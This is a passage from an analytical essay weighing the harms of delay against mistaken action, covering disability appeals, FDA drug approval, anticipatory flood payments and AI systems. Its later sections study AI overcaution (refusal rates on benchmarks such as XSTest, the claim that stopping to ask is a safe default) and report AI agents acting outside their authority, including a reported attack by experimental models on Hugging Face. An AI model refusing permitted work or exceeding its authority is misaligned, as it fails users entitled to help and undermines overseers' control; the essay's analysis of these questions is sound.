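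Waiting for an acne cream does little harm. Getting the wrong one also does little harm, since the likely side effects are redness and peeling, so convenience and price can reasonably decide whether to require prior approval. Checking a 10% sample of prescriptions each month may be enough for acne creams, but it would be risky for heart drugs. If a system wrote 500 prescriptions a month and 1% of them were wrong, the sample would have only about a 40% chance of including any of the five mistakes.

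## Payments and medicines that arrive too late

An agency that approves a disability claim late will usually pay the arrears, but this makes up for the delay only if the claimant could afford to wait. Suppose the agency owes a woman $1,000 a month and takes 18 months to approve her claim. If she has to borrow $1,000 at the start of each month at 2.5% simple monthly interest, she owes $22,275 by the time the agency pays her $18,000.

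The agency could close that gap by paying interest at the rate she paid. But no amount of interest will get her flat back if her landlord has let it to someone else, and if she has died, the arrears go to her relatives.

### Deaths during disability appeals

The U.S. Social Security Administration refuses many disability claims that it later accepts. In *Social Security Disability* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied about nine million appeals from fiscal years 2008 to 2019. It found that 49% of the people whose appeals had ended by then won benefits. The median wait from first claim to final decision was 561 days for people who claimed in 2010 and 839 days for those who claimed in 2015. About 1.2% of those who appealed, or 109,725 people, died while waiting for a final decision.

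The deaths of disability claimants during the wait do not show that waiting killed them. Claimants are often very ill, and some would have died just as soon if the agency had decided faster. GAO had no information on causes of death. It reports that 1.04% of appellants who claimed in 2011 died before a final decision, compared with 1.57% of those who claimed in 2015. The share who died rose by about half, but so did the median wait, from 572 days to 839. That is roughly the increase to expect if longer waits did not affect anyone's health and only allowed more time for deaths to occur.

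The agency's own actuaries reached a similar conclusion about people waiting for a hearing before a judge. In *Probability of Death While Pending an Administrative Law Judge Determination*, Goss, Walsh and Kestenbaum (2018) found that the death rate, adjusted for age and sex, fell slightly, from 0.98% a year in 2006 to 0.86% in 2017. The number of deaths rose because more people were waiting. The death rate among those waiting was two to three times that of the general population, but only about a quarter of the rate among workers in their first two years on the benefit. Neither comparison shows whether waiting causes deaths, because appellants are sicker than the public and healthier than new beneficiaries. They are healthier than new beneficiaries because the agency approves most dying claimants early and about half of appellants turn out not to qualify.

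Longer waits could still have had a small effect on mortality. Appellants died at 2.50 times the general rate in 2011 and 2.71 times in 2016, while the median wait for a hearing decision rose from 396 to 687 days. If longer waits caused the whole increase in that ratio, they account for about 750 of the 9,714 deaths in 2016. But the ratio was higher in 2007, at 2.88, and the recession that followed may have lowered it for a few years by bringing in healthier claimants.

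Better evidence that money affects death rates comes from people already on the benefit. In *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives*, Gelber, Moore and colleagues (2023) used kinks in the benefit formula, where payments start to rise more slowly with past earnings. They estimated that an extra $1,000 a year cut the annual death rate of poorer beneficiaries by roughly 0.2 to 0.35 percentage points. Withholding the whole benefit therefore probably causes some deaths. It would be wrong to multiply that estimate by the number of people waiting, because many appellants are less ill than beneficiaries and some have other income.

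The 109,725 deaths matter even if the delays caused none of them. If the people who died were as likely to qualify as other appellants, about 54,000 of them had a right to the benefit and spent their last months without it. Relatives can continue the appeal and collect the arrears, but the money comes too late for the person who needed it. An official estimating the loss from waiting should count this harm separately from any lives that earlier payment would have saved.

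### Bankruptcies and newer figures

About 48,000 people, or 1.3% of appellants, went bankrupt while appealing between 2014 and 2019. About 45% of them later won, so about 21,000 people received the benefit only after going bankrupt. GAO did not examine whether the wait contributed to the bankruptcies. Another 45,000 or so applicants had gone bankrupt before they applied, and about 90,000 after their final decision, so illness and lost wages may explain much of the total.

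An estimated 30,000 people died in fiscal 2023 while waiting for disability decisions from Social Security, according to the agency's chief actuary. Martin O'Malley, who then ran the Social Security Administration, gave the figure in an interview and blamed the delays on a lack of money and staff, as Nextgov/FCW's *30,000 died in fiscal 2023 waiting for disability decisions from Social Security* (2024) reports. He repeated the figure in *Testimony by Martin O'Malley*. The estimate includes people waiting for a first decision, while GAO counted only people who had appealed, about 11,000 of whom died each year by the late 2010s, so the two figures do not show that deaths nearly tripled.

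The queue for first decisions has since shortened. Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026) reports that pending claims fell from 1.27 million in June 2024 to 830,000. By 30 September 2026 the number had risen again to 911,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026). A first decision took 185 days on average, 24 days less than a year earlier, but the number of people waiting for a hearing rose from about 281,000 to 358,000 over the same year. Some claimants may therefore be getting a faster refusal followed by a longer wait, which the average time to a first decision alone would not show.

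### Work lost during the wait

Claimants can also lose their chance to return to work. A person who earns more than a set limit ($1,260 a month for most people in 2020) does not qualify, so she has to stay largely out of work until the agency decides. During that time her skills decline and she loses touch with her contacts.

Autor, Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2015) measured this loss in *Does Delay Cause Decay?* by comparing fast and slow examiners, much as the foster care studies compared strict and lenient investigators. State offices assign claims to examiners more or less at random. Slow examiners might also be stricter or more generous, so the economists separated the effect of waiting from the effect of receiving the benefit.

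Waiting an extra 2.1 months for the first decision lowered the share of applicants who later earned more than the limit by 0.36 percentage points (3.5%) and reduced applicants' average earnings by $178 a year (5.1%). These losses lasted for years and fell mainly on people who won benefits at the first attempt. Arrears replaced the benefits they had missed, but did not make up for the work they might have returned to.

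The effect on each person is small, and most of these applicants would not have gone back to substantial work anyway. But if the estimate holds for all of the roughly 2.3 million people who apply each year, a two-month delay would mean that about 8,000 fewer of them return to substantial work.

### What the courts assumed about back pay

In both *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, the agency would have repaid the withheld benefits if the recipient won later, so whether it had to hold a hearing before stopping payments depended largely on whether repayment would make up for the loss.

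The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) thought repayment inadequate because a welfare recipient has nothing to live on in the meantime, and because having to spend her time finding food and rent makes it harder for her to fight the decision. The second reason weakens the case for retrospective review, since the mistake itself makes the later review less likely to correct it. Under New York's rules, a hearing was due within ten working days and a decision within another twelve, but the Court noted a concession at oral argument that officials did not meet these limits.

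The Justices did not require a prior hearing in every case. They cited older decisions that had let officials seize rotten food and mislabelled vitamins before holding a hearing, because waiting would have endangered the public.

*Mathews* set out a general test. A court considers what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. These are nearly the same quantities as in the test for an approval rule. In the opinion, which FindLaw reprints, the majority admitted that review was slow and that wrongly cutting off benefits might cause significant hardship, but assumed that a disabled worker could usually fall back on savings, family or welfare. It also expected few mistakes because the decisions rested mostly on routine medical reports.

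Both assumptions were shaky. Welfare can fill the gap only if another office approves the claim in time. As for mistakes, in the early 1980s the Social Security Administration reviewed its disability rolls and told nearly half a million people that their benefits would stop. About 200,000 of them got their benefits back on appeal. In 1983, Congress began letting people keep their payments until a judge had decided their appeal, though they might have to repay the money if they lost. The statute gave recipients much of what Eldridge had failed to win in court.

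New applicants have no general right to be paid while they wait, which is another example of the baseline problem. One useful exception is the programme for poor disabled people, which can pay some applicants with severe conditions for up to six months before a formal decision. They usually keep the money even if the agency then finds that they are not disabled. The agency loses some money on mistaken cases, but the payments can help an applicant with no savings keep her home while the agency collects her medical records.

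### Paying before the flood

An agency can also avoid individual approvals by agreeing in advance on what will trigger payment. In July 2020, the World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of 23,434 households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh because forecasts showed that a severe flood was coming. Under the plan, a forecast about ten days ahead triggered preparations, and a firmer one about five days ahead triggered payment.

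In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), Pople, Hill and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better. They had also lost fewer possessions and borrowed on less costly terms.

This was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. It also mainly compared getting money with getting none, so it shows that $53 helped but is weaker evidence that $53 before a flood does more good than $53 a month later. There is good reason to expect that it does, because a family paid early can buy food or move its animals while the roads are still dry.

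A trigger of this kind will sometimes pay people when no severe flood follows. If the forecast is right 60% of the time, the agency spends about $88, including false alarms, for each household that gets $53 before a real flood. If a dollar paid on a false alarm did no good, a dollar paid before a flood would have to do 1.67 times as much good as one paid afterwards for the scheme to be worthwhile. If a dollar paid on a false alarm did half as much good as one paid after a flood, the figure would fall to 1.33. The second assumption seems more realistic, because the families are poor even without a flood.

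The money is spent either way, however, and a small fund might have nothing left when the next flood comes. The trigger will also miss some floods, so the agency still needs a way to pay people the forecast missed. The method works only because a river gauge reading applies nearly equally to neighbouring households. No comparable measurement shows whether someone's back injury prevents her from working.

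### The cost of slower drug approval

Before 1962, an American company could generally start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the FDA objected. In 1962 Congress reversed this default by requiring the FDA's approval before a drug could be sold. It also began requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, not just that they were safe.

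Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the stricter 1962 drug law had harmed consumers. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. To value the missing drugs, he used sales figures to infer what buyers would have paid for them. He also tested whether the law had kept useless drugs off the market. If companies had sold many useless drugs before 1962, doctors should have learned to avoid them, and sales of new drugs should have faded faster then than they did under the law. He found little sign of this. He concluded that the law harmed consumers about as much as a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

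Sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works. A patient who recovers will often credit the pill, and her doctor may do the same. After 1962, expert panels examined the drugs that the FDA had let onto the market on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the FDA had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many of these may have sold badly, so the figure does not refute Peltzman, but it suggests that the market was slower to reject useless drugs than he assumed.

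The decline also had causes other than the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which had no equivalent law at the time. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. American regulation probably explains much of the difference, but Peltzman's method attributed nearly all of the American decline to it.

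Patients who wait for a drug that saves lives abroad may not be clearly worse off. British doctors could prescribe the heart drug practolol from 1970, but the FDA never approved it. A large trial in 1975 found that it reduced deaths after heart attacks. By then doctors had also discovered that it could damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker soon withdrew the tablets. An estimate of how many Americans practolol might have saved should also include how many it would have injured.

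### How much evidence to require

When regulators require stronger evidence from a trial, they approve fewer ineffective drugs but reject more effective ones. The FDA usually expects a false-positive rate of 2.5%, meaning that a drug with no benefit has a 2.5% chance of passing the trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) ask whether that rate should be the same for every disease.

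One analysis of drug trials estimates the harm from approving a useless drug, mainly its side effects, and the harm from rejecting one that works, which depends on how much death and disability the disease causes. It also includes the harm to trial patients who get the worse treatment. It then finds the trial size and approval threshold that minimize the total expected harm, assuming before the trial that the drug has a 50% chance of working.

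A simplified version for a trial of fixed size follows from the action threshold, with approval as the action and *p* as the chance before the trial that the drug works. Suppose the trial produces a score *z* that varies around 0 for a useless drug and around 2.8 for one that works, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The regulator should approve the drug when

*z* > 1.4 + ln(*K*)/2.8, where *K* = (1 − *p*)*A*/(*pW*).

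If the drug is as likely to work as not, and approving a useless drug is as bad as refusing a useful one, *K* is 1 and the best false-positive rate is about 8%. The usual 2.5% makes sense if wrongly approving is about 4.8 times as bad as wrongly refusing, and 25% makes sense if wrongly refusing is about 7.6 times as bad as wrongly approving.

For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, Isakov and colleagues found that the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By their estimate, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others.

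A looser standard also saves time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works, a trial with a 25% false-positive rate needs less than a third as many patients as one with a 2.5% rate. For a rare disease, that could bring the decision forward by years.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that half the drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs in trials like the one above, and 500 of them work. At a 25% rate, regulators would approve 125 useless drugs and refuse about 8 useful ones. At the usual rate, they would approve about 13 useless drugs and refuse about 100 useful ones. But if only 100 of the 1,000 drugs work, regulators using the 25% rate would approve 225 useless drugs and about 98 useful ones, so most of the newly approved drugs would have side effects and no benefit. The best rate would then be about 7%, even if refusing a useful drug is still 7.6 times as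 bad as approving a useless one. Drugs for pancreatic cancer, the disease with the most striking result, have often failed in late trials, so 50% may be too optimistic for them.

### Evidence that later patients need

Approving a drug early can also prevent doctors from ever learning whether it works. Once patients can get a drug on prescription, few will join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and the company has less reason to pay for one.

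Something similar happened in the 1990s with a breast cancer treatment that no regulator had to approve. More than 20,000 American women had very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of bone marrow or stem cells, most of them outside any trial. Researchers struggled to recruit for the trials because a woman who joined might be assigned to ordinary chemotherapy. Most of the trials did not report until 1999. They found no clear gain in survival, and the treatment had killed some of the women.

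A larger *A* can account for this objection in the calculation above. If a later trial shows after three years that a drug is useless, the harm from mistakenly approving it lasts three years. If early approval means that nobody completes the trial, the harm might last fifteen. Multiplying *A* by five lowers the best false-positive rate for the severe disease from 25% to about 11%, which is still far above the current 2.5%. The objection therefore supports a stricter standard than Isakov and colleagues propose, but not necessarily the current one.

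The FDA's accelerated approval programme, begun in 1992, is a compromise. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, and require the company to confirm the benefit later. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 such approvals for more than five years. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Some of the other drugs may still prove useful, since some trials were unfinished, but patients had taken them for years without knowing whether they worked.

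A 2022 law lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This makes early approval easier to reverse, because patients are already enrolled and the trial will produce results whether or not the company wants them. Strict standards do not produce evidence by themselves. If a company abandons a drug because the trial would cost too much, later patients learn nothing about it.

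### Victims nobody can name

Critics of the FDA often argue that it is too cautious because the public blames it more for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. Journalists can interview people injured by an approved drug, but nobody can identify which patients died because a good drug was delayed. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could not find a single congressional inquiry into a failure to approve a drug, while there had been too many hearings on approvals to count.

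Thalidomide, a sedative sold in many other countries around 1960, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children and shaped American attitudes toward drug approval. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who repeatedly declined to clear it, became a national hero. No reviewer has become equally famous for approving a good drug quickly. But Kelsey was applying safety rules that already existed, so her success is little help in judging whether the later requirement to prove effectiveness was worth the delay.

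People harmed by delay can draw attention to themselves if they know what they are waiting for. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and accelerated approval followed four years later. Carpenter (2002), in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had more press coverage or better organised patient groups. In 2012, Downing and colleagues reported that the FDA reviewed new drugs faster than its European and Canadian counterparts. The FDA therefore did not care only about people harmed by the drugs it approved.

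Fear of blame can also push officials to act, as it does in child protection after publicity about a child's death. In disability benefits, the person harmed by waiting is identifiable, while the cost of a mistaken payment is spread across millions of taxpayers. If agencies responded only to how visible a harm is, they would process disability claims quickly. The delays probably have more to do with staff and money, as O'Malley said.

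Visibility probably affects which delays get attention. GAO counted deaths among appellants by matching two sets of government records, because two members of Congress asked it to. Nobody could make such a count for a delayed drug, because there is no record of who would have taken it. Researchers can only estimate the deaths once a trial has shown how well the drug works. Carpenter's evidence suggests that patients whose disease has no organised group and little press coverage are the most likely to wait without anyone making that estimate.

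## Whether stopping to ask is a safe default for AI systems

Engineers who build AI agents usually want an agent to stop and ask a person when it is unsure, because they think stopping does no harm. That is usually true of a coding assistant, but not of software that releases emergency rent payments.

Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving a pensioner's rent payments to a new bank. It cancels the old payment, becomes unsure about the new account number and stops to ask. If nobody replies before the rent is due, it goes unpaid.

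### Why a cautious default is attractive

The best defence of stopping to ask, even if it can cause harm, is that nobody has yet shown that AI systems have good enough judgement to decide when to skip approval, and that their mistakes can repeat on a large scale. A benefits officer who misunderstands a rule about student income gets some of her own files wrong, but software that misapplies the rule does so in every office that uses it. If the software handles 50,000 files a month and the rule matters in 2% of them, it makes the same mistake 1,000 times a month. If it had stopped to ask the first time, one correct answer could have prevented nearly all of those mistakes.

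AI agents have also acted outside their authority. The tv3.lt article *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that California sued OpenAI over a July 2026 attack by its experimental models on the AI platform Hugging Face. The state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, which, if true, is another reason for caution.

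A default with exceptions is also easy to abuse. If an agent may skip approval whenever waiting would do serious harm, people can misuse it by inventing an emergency. For example, a fraudster asking the welfare agency's software for rent money could claim to face eviction the next day.

These are good reasons for caution, but mistaken delays can also happen on a large scale. If the software wrongly treats every joint lease as suspicious, it will hold up every tenant who has one. The agency may also take longer to notice the error, because each case looks like an ordinary pause.

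A stricter proposal would have an agent check a list of required conditions and block the action if any of them fails, whatever the expected benefit. The conditions might be that the action is lawful, within the agent's authority and reversible. The proposal is appealing because the agent would otherwise rely on its own estimate of the benefit, and if its judgement is unproven, a very large estimate may simply be the result of a large error.

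Each added condition, however, blocks more warranted actions. If each one wrongly rejects 5% of them, independently of the others, five conditions block about 23% and ten block about 40%. A final veto also amounts to setting *W*, the loss from waiting, to zero. The rule is easier to defend if a failed condition only sends the action to a person, who can still approve it. A final veto makes most sense for actions that are almost never warranted, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, because it then blocks few good actions.

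### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the system passed the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" and did not contact the police.

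On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia. According to Newsday (2026), she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five students aged 12 or 13 at the local school.

OpenAI's software followed the usual recommendation when it flagged something worrying and referred it to people for a decision. If not telling the police was an error, it was a wrongful refusal rather than a delay. More than seven months passed between the review and the shooting, so even a week-long review would have taken only about 3% of the available time. To change the outcome, OpenAI would have needed different criteria or a different judgement about the file.

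The case was also borderline, since people who knew the evidence disagreed about it. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. The victims' families allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended telling the authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

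OpenAI's threshold worked much like the veto rule. It required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, so a credible threat that was not imminent did not meet it, however many people might die. The imminence requirement is odd when the aim is prevention, because police, doctors and relatives have the most time to help when an attack is still months away, which is also when a reviewer is least likely to call it imminent. The requirement makes more sense as a protection against reporting people for passing thoughts.

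As a holding measure, the ban did little to reduce the danger. It could stop Van Rootselaar from getting further help through that account, but it did not affect her state of mind or her access to guns. She also had a second account, which O'Leary says OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

Nobody knows whether telling the police would have prevented the shooting. Newsday reports that Van Rootselaar had a history of contact with police over her mental health. Officers who read her messages might have searched the house for weapons or concluded that they already knew about her problems. An estimate of the loss from not reporting her should account for the chance that the police would not have prevented the shooting.

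### How OpenAI changed its rule

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible several months before the letter, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a weapon and a date. She added that OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today. That is a significant concession, but she made it with hindsight, 16 days after the shooting, and it does not prove that the reviewers were unreasonable in June.

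OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) commits the company to notifying the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Trained staff review what the automated systems flag, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The new rule keeps the old wording, so the change is mostly in how reviewers apply the threshold, which outsiders cannot see.

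OpenAI's reports to law enforcement have risen sharply. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, says the company previously made about 15 to 30 a year. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, OpenAI's investigators pressed for many more, while its lawyers argued for more privacy. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total for those three months at more than 200. At that pace, OpenAI would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 times the high end of the earlier range.

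More users and better detection may explain some of that increase. OpenAI claims that the reports are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it has not published how many led to arrests or how many concerned people who posed no danger, so the figures don't show whether it is reporting the right people.

### When police visit the wrong person

A mistaken report can do serious harm. OpenAI has warned about the distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. Futurism suggests that someone could make violent threats to ChatGPT in another person's name to get armed officers to raid that person's home. It also reports readers' concern that armed police often make a mental health crisis worse, and mentions a man police killed during a crisis involving a chatbot.

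Some reports have clearly been useful. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and recorded the places she often visited. OpenAI told the FBI. The man later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had no guns, but OpenAI's report still seems warranted on those facts.

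Other cases are harder to judge. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days over messages about killing his son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. If OpenAI did withhold the chatbot's replies, the investigators could not see whether ChatGPT had encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that Anthropic also reported a user, a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after describing violent ideas to its chatbot, Claude.

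These cases became public because they led to an arrest or a charge. When officers visit a frightened teenager, find no danger and leave, the visit usually produces no court record or news story. Counting only the known cases therefore makes the reports look more accurate than they are.

### One shooting is a poor guide to how many people to report

The Tumbler Ridge shooting, like a publicised child death, does not show where the threshold should be, because that depends on how many users similar to the shooter never attack anyone.

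In an invented example, each attack would kill eight people, a report to the police prevents half of the attacks it concerns, and one police visit in 10,000 ends with an officer killing somebody. If one reported user in 1,000 would otherwise have attacked, 1,000 reports save four lives on average and lead to 0.1 deaths. If only one in 100,000 would have attacked, it takes 100,000 reports to save four lives, and officers kill about ten people during the visits. The example leaves out lost privacy, needless arrests and the people who stop confiding in anyone. But the right policy could be very different in the two cases, and we cannot learn from a single shooting which is closer to the truth.

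Mint describes a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school with ChatGPT. He uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and employees know of no violence by him since. From the published descriptions, his messages seem at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's. A rule strict enough to catch her would probably have caught him too, along with many people whose messages were milder.

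That does not make the Texas decision right. If the teenager had a 2% chance of attacking his school, a careful visit would probably have been justified, even though there would have been no attack in 98 cases out of 100.

Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers said none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This supports OpenAI's claim that nobody could have predicted this particular attack. It is less relevant to whether Van Rootselaar was dangerous, since a person can describe shootings for days without naming a place, which OpenAI's revised criteria account for.

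Outsiders cannot properly check any of this while the messages remain secret. OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full record sealed, arguing that disclosure could affect the police investigation. The provincial government and the school district want only the sensitive parts sealed. The British Columbia government also says that OpenAI refused to share the chat history with it (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Separately, the company is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

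### A duty to report

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting, from victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district. McIntyre reports that one plaintiff relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots. The court has scheduled a hearing for 17 December on whether the case belongs in British Columbia instead.

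Another lawsuit alleges a similar error. Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* describes a woman's claim that OpenAI's system flagged her former boyfriend's account over "mass casualty weapons" and suspended it, but the company restored his access after human review. In November 2025 she sent the company evidence that he was harassing her. Police arrested him two months later on charges that included communicating bomb threats. If her account is accurate, the human reviewers were less cautious than the automated system and removed the only restriction in place.

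In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante (2026) argues that AI companies should not set their own thresholds for telling the police. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals must report some dangerous patients. AI companies in Canada have no comparable duty, and Giansante thinks their incentives favour inaction as long as they face no consequences for wrong decisions.

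She is right that a company deciding in private may give too little weight to strangers whom its users might hurt. But a duty that punishes only missed reports could lead companies to report too much. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a theoretical model that heavy fines for missed reports can lead banks to report so many transactions that the authorities struggle to find the important ones. A legal duty would work better if the regulator also checked how many reports were needless. The 41 lawsuits may already have changed OpenAI's incentives, since all concern a report it did not make.

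Reports about child sexual abuse are an imperfect model for reports about possible violence. American law requires companies to report apparent abuse material that they find, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026. A reviewer can often identify an illegal image by looking at it, but may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a description of a shooting is part of a novel, a fantasy or a plan.

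### What developers tell their models

The Tumbler Ridge case involved a decision by a company, but developers also have to decide how far their models should act on their own judgement. OpenAI says its Model Spec, which sets out its principles, aims to maximise helpfulness and user freedom while minimising harm "through sensible defaults". Under that aim, an answer can be too cautious as well as too risky.

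Anthropic is more explicit in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. It says an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe and excessive caution is a real risk. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid needless waiting, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work until the answer comes. But it also wants Claude to take special care before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

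Anthropic accepts that this caution will sometimes lose something of value. For now, it wants Claude to rule out reporting human wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, even where a conscientious professional might report it. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could be serious, and that society has no established way to handle such reports from an AI. Under this approach, a model that encountered a user like Van Rootselaar would not call the police itself, and any report would have to come from people at the company.

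The constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one against helping with biological weapons. Claude can always obey all of them by refusing, though Anthropic adds that refusing may still be wrong for other reasons. The prohibitions limit what Claude does and do not require it to stop other people from doing the same things, so they prioritize not causing harm over preventing it.

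Anthropic's position is reasonable for a model whose judgement nobody can yet verify, but it depends on a person being available to act when the model does not. If a company's reviewers are slow or its threshold is badly chosen, a model that always defers to them will repeat their errors. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but it is not evidence that Claude does.

### Over-cautious answers

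*XSTest* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, measures how often chatbots refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program that will not close. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of them outright. That model is now very old, and its refusals often seemed to depend on single alarming words.

Health questions are a harder test because the same information can help one person and harm another. A parent may ask how much paracetamol is dangerous because a toddler has just swallowed some, while someone else may ask because he wants to hurt himself. Refusing both protects the second person if he cannot find the answer elsewhere, but it fails the parent when minutes may matter. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026) tested 30 models on 31,920 harmless questions about subjects such as self-harm and medical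 misinformation. Some of the most safety-focused models refused up to 80% of the hardest questions.

These tests use questions chosen because they look dangerous, so the results do not show how often an ordinary patient is refused. The tests also do not record what happens after a refusal. A person who gets no answer may ring a doctor, search the web or give up, and the harm is very different in each case.

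A low rate of dangerous answers is not enough to show that a model is safe, because a model that refuses everything never gives one. Röttger and colleagues therefore paired their safe questions with 200 unsafe ones and measured both needless refusals and dangerous answers. Suppose 1,000 people ask health questions, 20 of which are dangerous to answer. A cautious model answers one of the dangerous questions and refuses 196 (20%) of the harmless ones. A more permissive model answers four of the dangerous questions and refuses about 20 (2%) of the harmless ones. The cautious model is better only if a dangerous answer is more than about 59 times as bad as a needless refusal. That may well be true for questions about suicide methods, but it is unlikely for questions about a mild rash.

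A partial answer is often better than either a full answer or a refusal. The model can tell the parent to ring a poison control centre at once and explain which symptoms need an ambulance, without saying what dose would be lethal. OpenAI describes a similar approach to questions about violence, in which ChatGPT discusses the subject but omits detailed instructions. This is like a holding measure, because the person gets some help immediately even if the model cannot tell what he intends.

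Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI will restrict the practical information ChatGPT gives teenagers about weapons, even when a question "appears harmless". The restriction might prevent an attack, and most teenagers lose little from it. But a 16-year-old who wants to know how to lock away his father's hunting rifle may get a worse answer, and OpenAI will not know whether the restriction is worthwhile unless it counts such cases.

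OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to including error rates for the system that guesses a user's age, and it has not promised them for its police reports either. To measure both kinds of error in its police reporting, OpenAI would need to find out what happened to a sample of the people it reported and a sample of those it considered reporting but did not. The second group would be harder to study, because following them would invade the privacy that the decision not to report was meant to protect. An independent body could instead reassess old files without knowing what the users later did. This would not reveal every mistake, but it would show how often qualified reviewers disagree and whether OpenAI's threshold is stricter or looser than theirs.

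## Acting first and seeking approval afterwards

Some rules let an official act at once in an emergency, provided she asks for approval soon afterwards. This reduces the harm caused by waiting. The later review can stop an unwarranted action, but it can't prevent the harm done before then.

### Live face recognition in Europe

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a rule of this kind for police cameras. Under *Article 5*, police may use software to identify people in public places in real time only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing an imminent threat to life. National law must permit the practice, and a judge or an independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance.

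In a justified emergency, police may start without authorisation, but they must request it without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results.

Suppose a man abducts a girl at seven on a Saturday evening, and police think he is taking her to a railway station. If no judge is available until Sunday morning, the exception lets police use the cameras to look for him during the hours when they are most likely to find him.

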